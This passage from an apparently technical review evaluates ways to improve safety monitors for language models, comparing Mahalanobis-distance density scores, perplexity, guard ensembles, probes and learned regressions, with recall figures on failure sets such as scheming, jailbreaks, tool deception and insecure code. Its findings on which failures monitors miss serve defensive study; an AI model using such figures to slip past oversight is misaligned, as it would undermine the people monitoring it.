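Perplexity is the obvious alternative to a density score for text. In MOOD, adding perplexity gained 3.5 points on average over the six guards, compared with 5.1 for Mahalanobis distance. Adding the distance to a guard that already had perplexity gained a further 2.2 points on average, less than half of the 5.1, and only 0.2 on two of the six guards. The distance also takes less compute, because it reuses activations that the guard already computes, whereas perplexity requires running a second fine-tuned model.

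Adding a second guard might help as much as adding a density score, by averaging out mistakes. Feng and colleagues trained ensembles of five guards and used the highest of the five scores. Average recall fell from 38.8% to 37.1% on Gemma 2 9B and rose from 32.0% to 33.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. The five guards shared a base model and training data, and their outputs were highly correlated, so a guard of a different design is a stronger control. Feng and colleagues also instruction-tuned a model and prompted it to rate its own certainty about whether a conversation was acceptable. Adding that rating gained 1.5 points on average, less than adding Mahalanobis distance, but on Gemma 2 27B it gained 2.0 points, while perplexity and distance together gained 0.4. Used alone on that model, the rating detected nothing at 1% FPR, so a detector's results on its own are a poor guide to how much it will add to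 an existing monitor.

Text length can separate datasets for reasons unrelated to safety. Feng and colleagues compared the lengths and reading levels of their test and training conversations and found that the distributions overlapped considerably. This is only weak evidence against a length effect. If the lengths in two datasets followed normal distributions one standard deviation apart, the distributions would share about 62% of their area, but a score based on length alone would still have an AUROC of 0.76. A better control is to replace S_OOD with the token count, or to compare the monitors within narrow bands of length.

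Kramár and colleagues found that prompt length can strongly affect a score. One of their probes, which keeps the highest value over all tokens, flagged 1.9% of short harmless prompts and 44% of very long ones. Another, which averages over tokens, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. A token-level density score that takes a maximum or a mean could have the same errors.

The remaining control is a probe trained on the same data. If the existing monitor takes only text as input, a density score may help just because it uses activations, and a supervised probe on those activations could help more. In MOOD, the guard is already a classifier on the activations that the distance uses, so this control is largely built in. Elsewhere, the control needs a strong probe. In a side experiment on public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic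 regression, which is also a linear classifier, had reached 0.944 in earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. A density score could therefore have beaten their probe by 0.05 and still done worse than the earlier logistic regression.

### Spending the effort on labels instead

An operator could also collect more labelled failures. Feng and colleagues trained guards on the original data plus six of the seven failure sets and tested each on the set left out. For Gemma 2 9B, average recall over the seven sets was 51.8% for these retrained guards, compared with 31.3% for the original guard and 39.2% for the original guard with both OOD scores. Part of the advantage comes from the two tool-deception sets, which resemble each other. Without them, the averages are 58.3% for the retrained guards, 43.2% for the original guard and 54.3% for the original guard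 with both scores.

Extra labels raised recall on scheming to 81.6%, compared with 51.4% for OOD scores. On jailbreaks, OOD scores did better, with 70.0% recall compared with 61.2%. Neither remedy reached 2% on insecure code. Feng and colleagues did not report results for a guard with both remedies, the comparison that an operator with a growing collection of failures would most want.

Feng and colleagues conclude that diverse training data do not reliably improve detection of new failures. They compare one guard trained on six extra sets with the union of six guards, each trained on one extra set. If the single guard does no better, the benefit presumably comes from test sets that resemble the training sets, not from diversity. But each of the six guards has its own 1% FPR threshold, so the union, which follows the either-detector rule from the start of this section, can have an FPR of up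 to 6%. This favours the union. On Gemma 2 9B, the single guard still averaged 51.8% against the union's 47.0%, although it did worse on jailbreaks, sycophancy and controlling answers. At equal FPRs its lead would probably be larger, so diversity may help more than they conclude.

### Learning how to combine the scores

MOOD's combination has one weight and uses one layer. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) trained a regression to combine distances from every layer. They wanted to predict which of a model's answers are wrong or poor, and the existing monitor was the probability that the model assigns to its own answer.

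At each layer, they fitted a Gaussian to the token activations from good answers only, then scored each token of a new answer and averaged the scores. Leaving poor answers out of the fit made a large difference on two datasets. The best version used the relative Mahalanobis distance, with a background Gaussian fitted to generated tokens from other text. They then compressed the layer scores to ten components and used a linear regression to predict answer quality from those components and the answer's probability.

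Examples used to fit the Gaussians score too low, so Vazhentsev and colleagues split the training data in two. They fitted the Gaussians on one part and trained the regression on the distances of examples in the other. They then refitted the Gaussians on all the training data and kept the regression unchanged.

This last step uses the data efficiently but shifts the scores. If the first fit uses 12,500 independent tokens in 4,096 dimensions and the final fit uses 25,000, distances on new data will be about 20% lower than the distances used to train the regression. If every layer's distance shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of answers by distance hardly changes, but the distances contribute less to the combined score relative to the probability. If the first fit uses 100,000 tokens and the final fit uses 200,000, the drop is only about 2%.

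They plot average answer quality as the system discards the most doubtful answers first, and measure success by the area under that curve. The area is scaled so that random discarding scores 0 and perfect discarding scores 1. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on five datasets. In the "other datasets" columns, the training data came from every dataset except the one being tested. The hybrid ranks answers with typical activations by probability alone, and mixes in the density score for the rest.

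| Dataset | Probability alone | Regression, same dataset | Regression, other datasets | Hybrid, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (summaries of chats) | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.770 |

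With training data from the same dataset, the regression improved on probability in four of the five cases, sometimes by a wide margin. With other training data, it did worse than probability alone on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. The hybrid never fell noticeably below probability in these rows, and it gained mostly on SciQ and MMLU. When a working monitor's future inputs are uncertain, it seems safer to let the new score affect the result only where activations are atypical, though the evidence comes from wrong answers, not harmful ones.

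Vazhentsev and colleagues also compared their method with SAPLMA, a supervised probe on activations. Even without answer probability, the density regression beat SAPLMA in 13 of 16 comparisons. The comparison is a reasonable control, although the probe used only one middle layer and the regression used all layers. When the probe was trained on other datasets, its score fell from 0.490 to 0.129 on MedQUAD and from 0.481 to below zero on MMLU.

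A separate test on Mistral 7B measured how well the methods detected false claims within long answers. The density regression alone had an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.716 for a probability score designed for claims, but the hybrid of the two reached 0.750.
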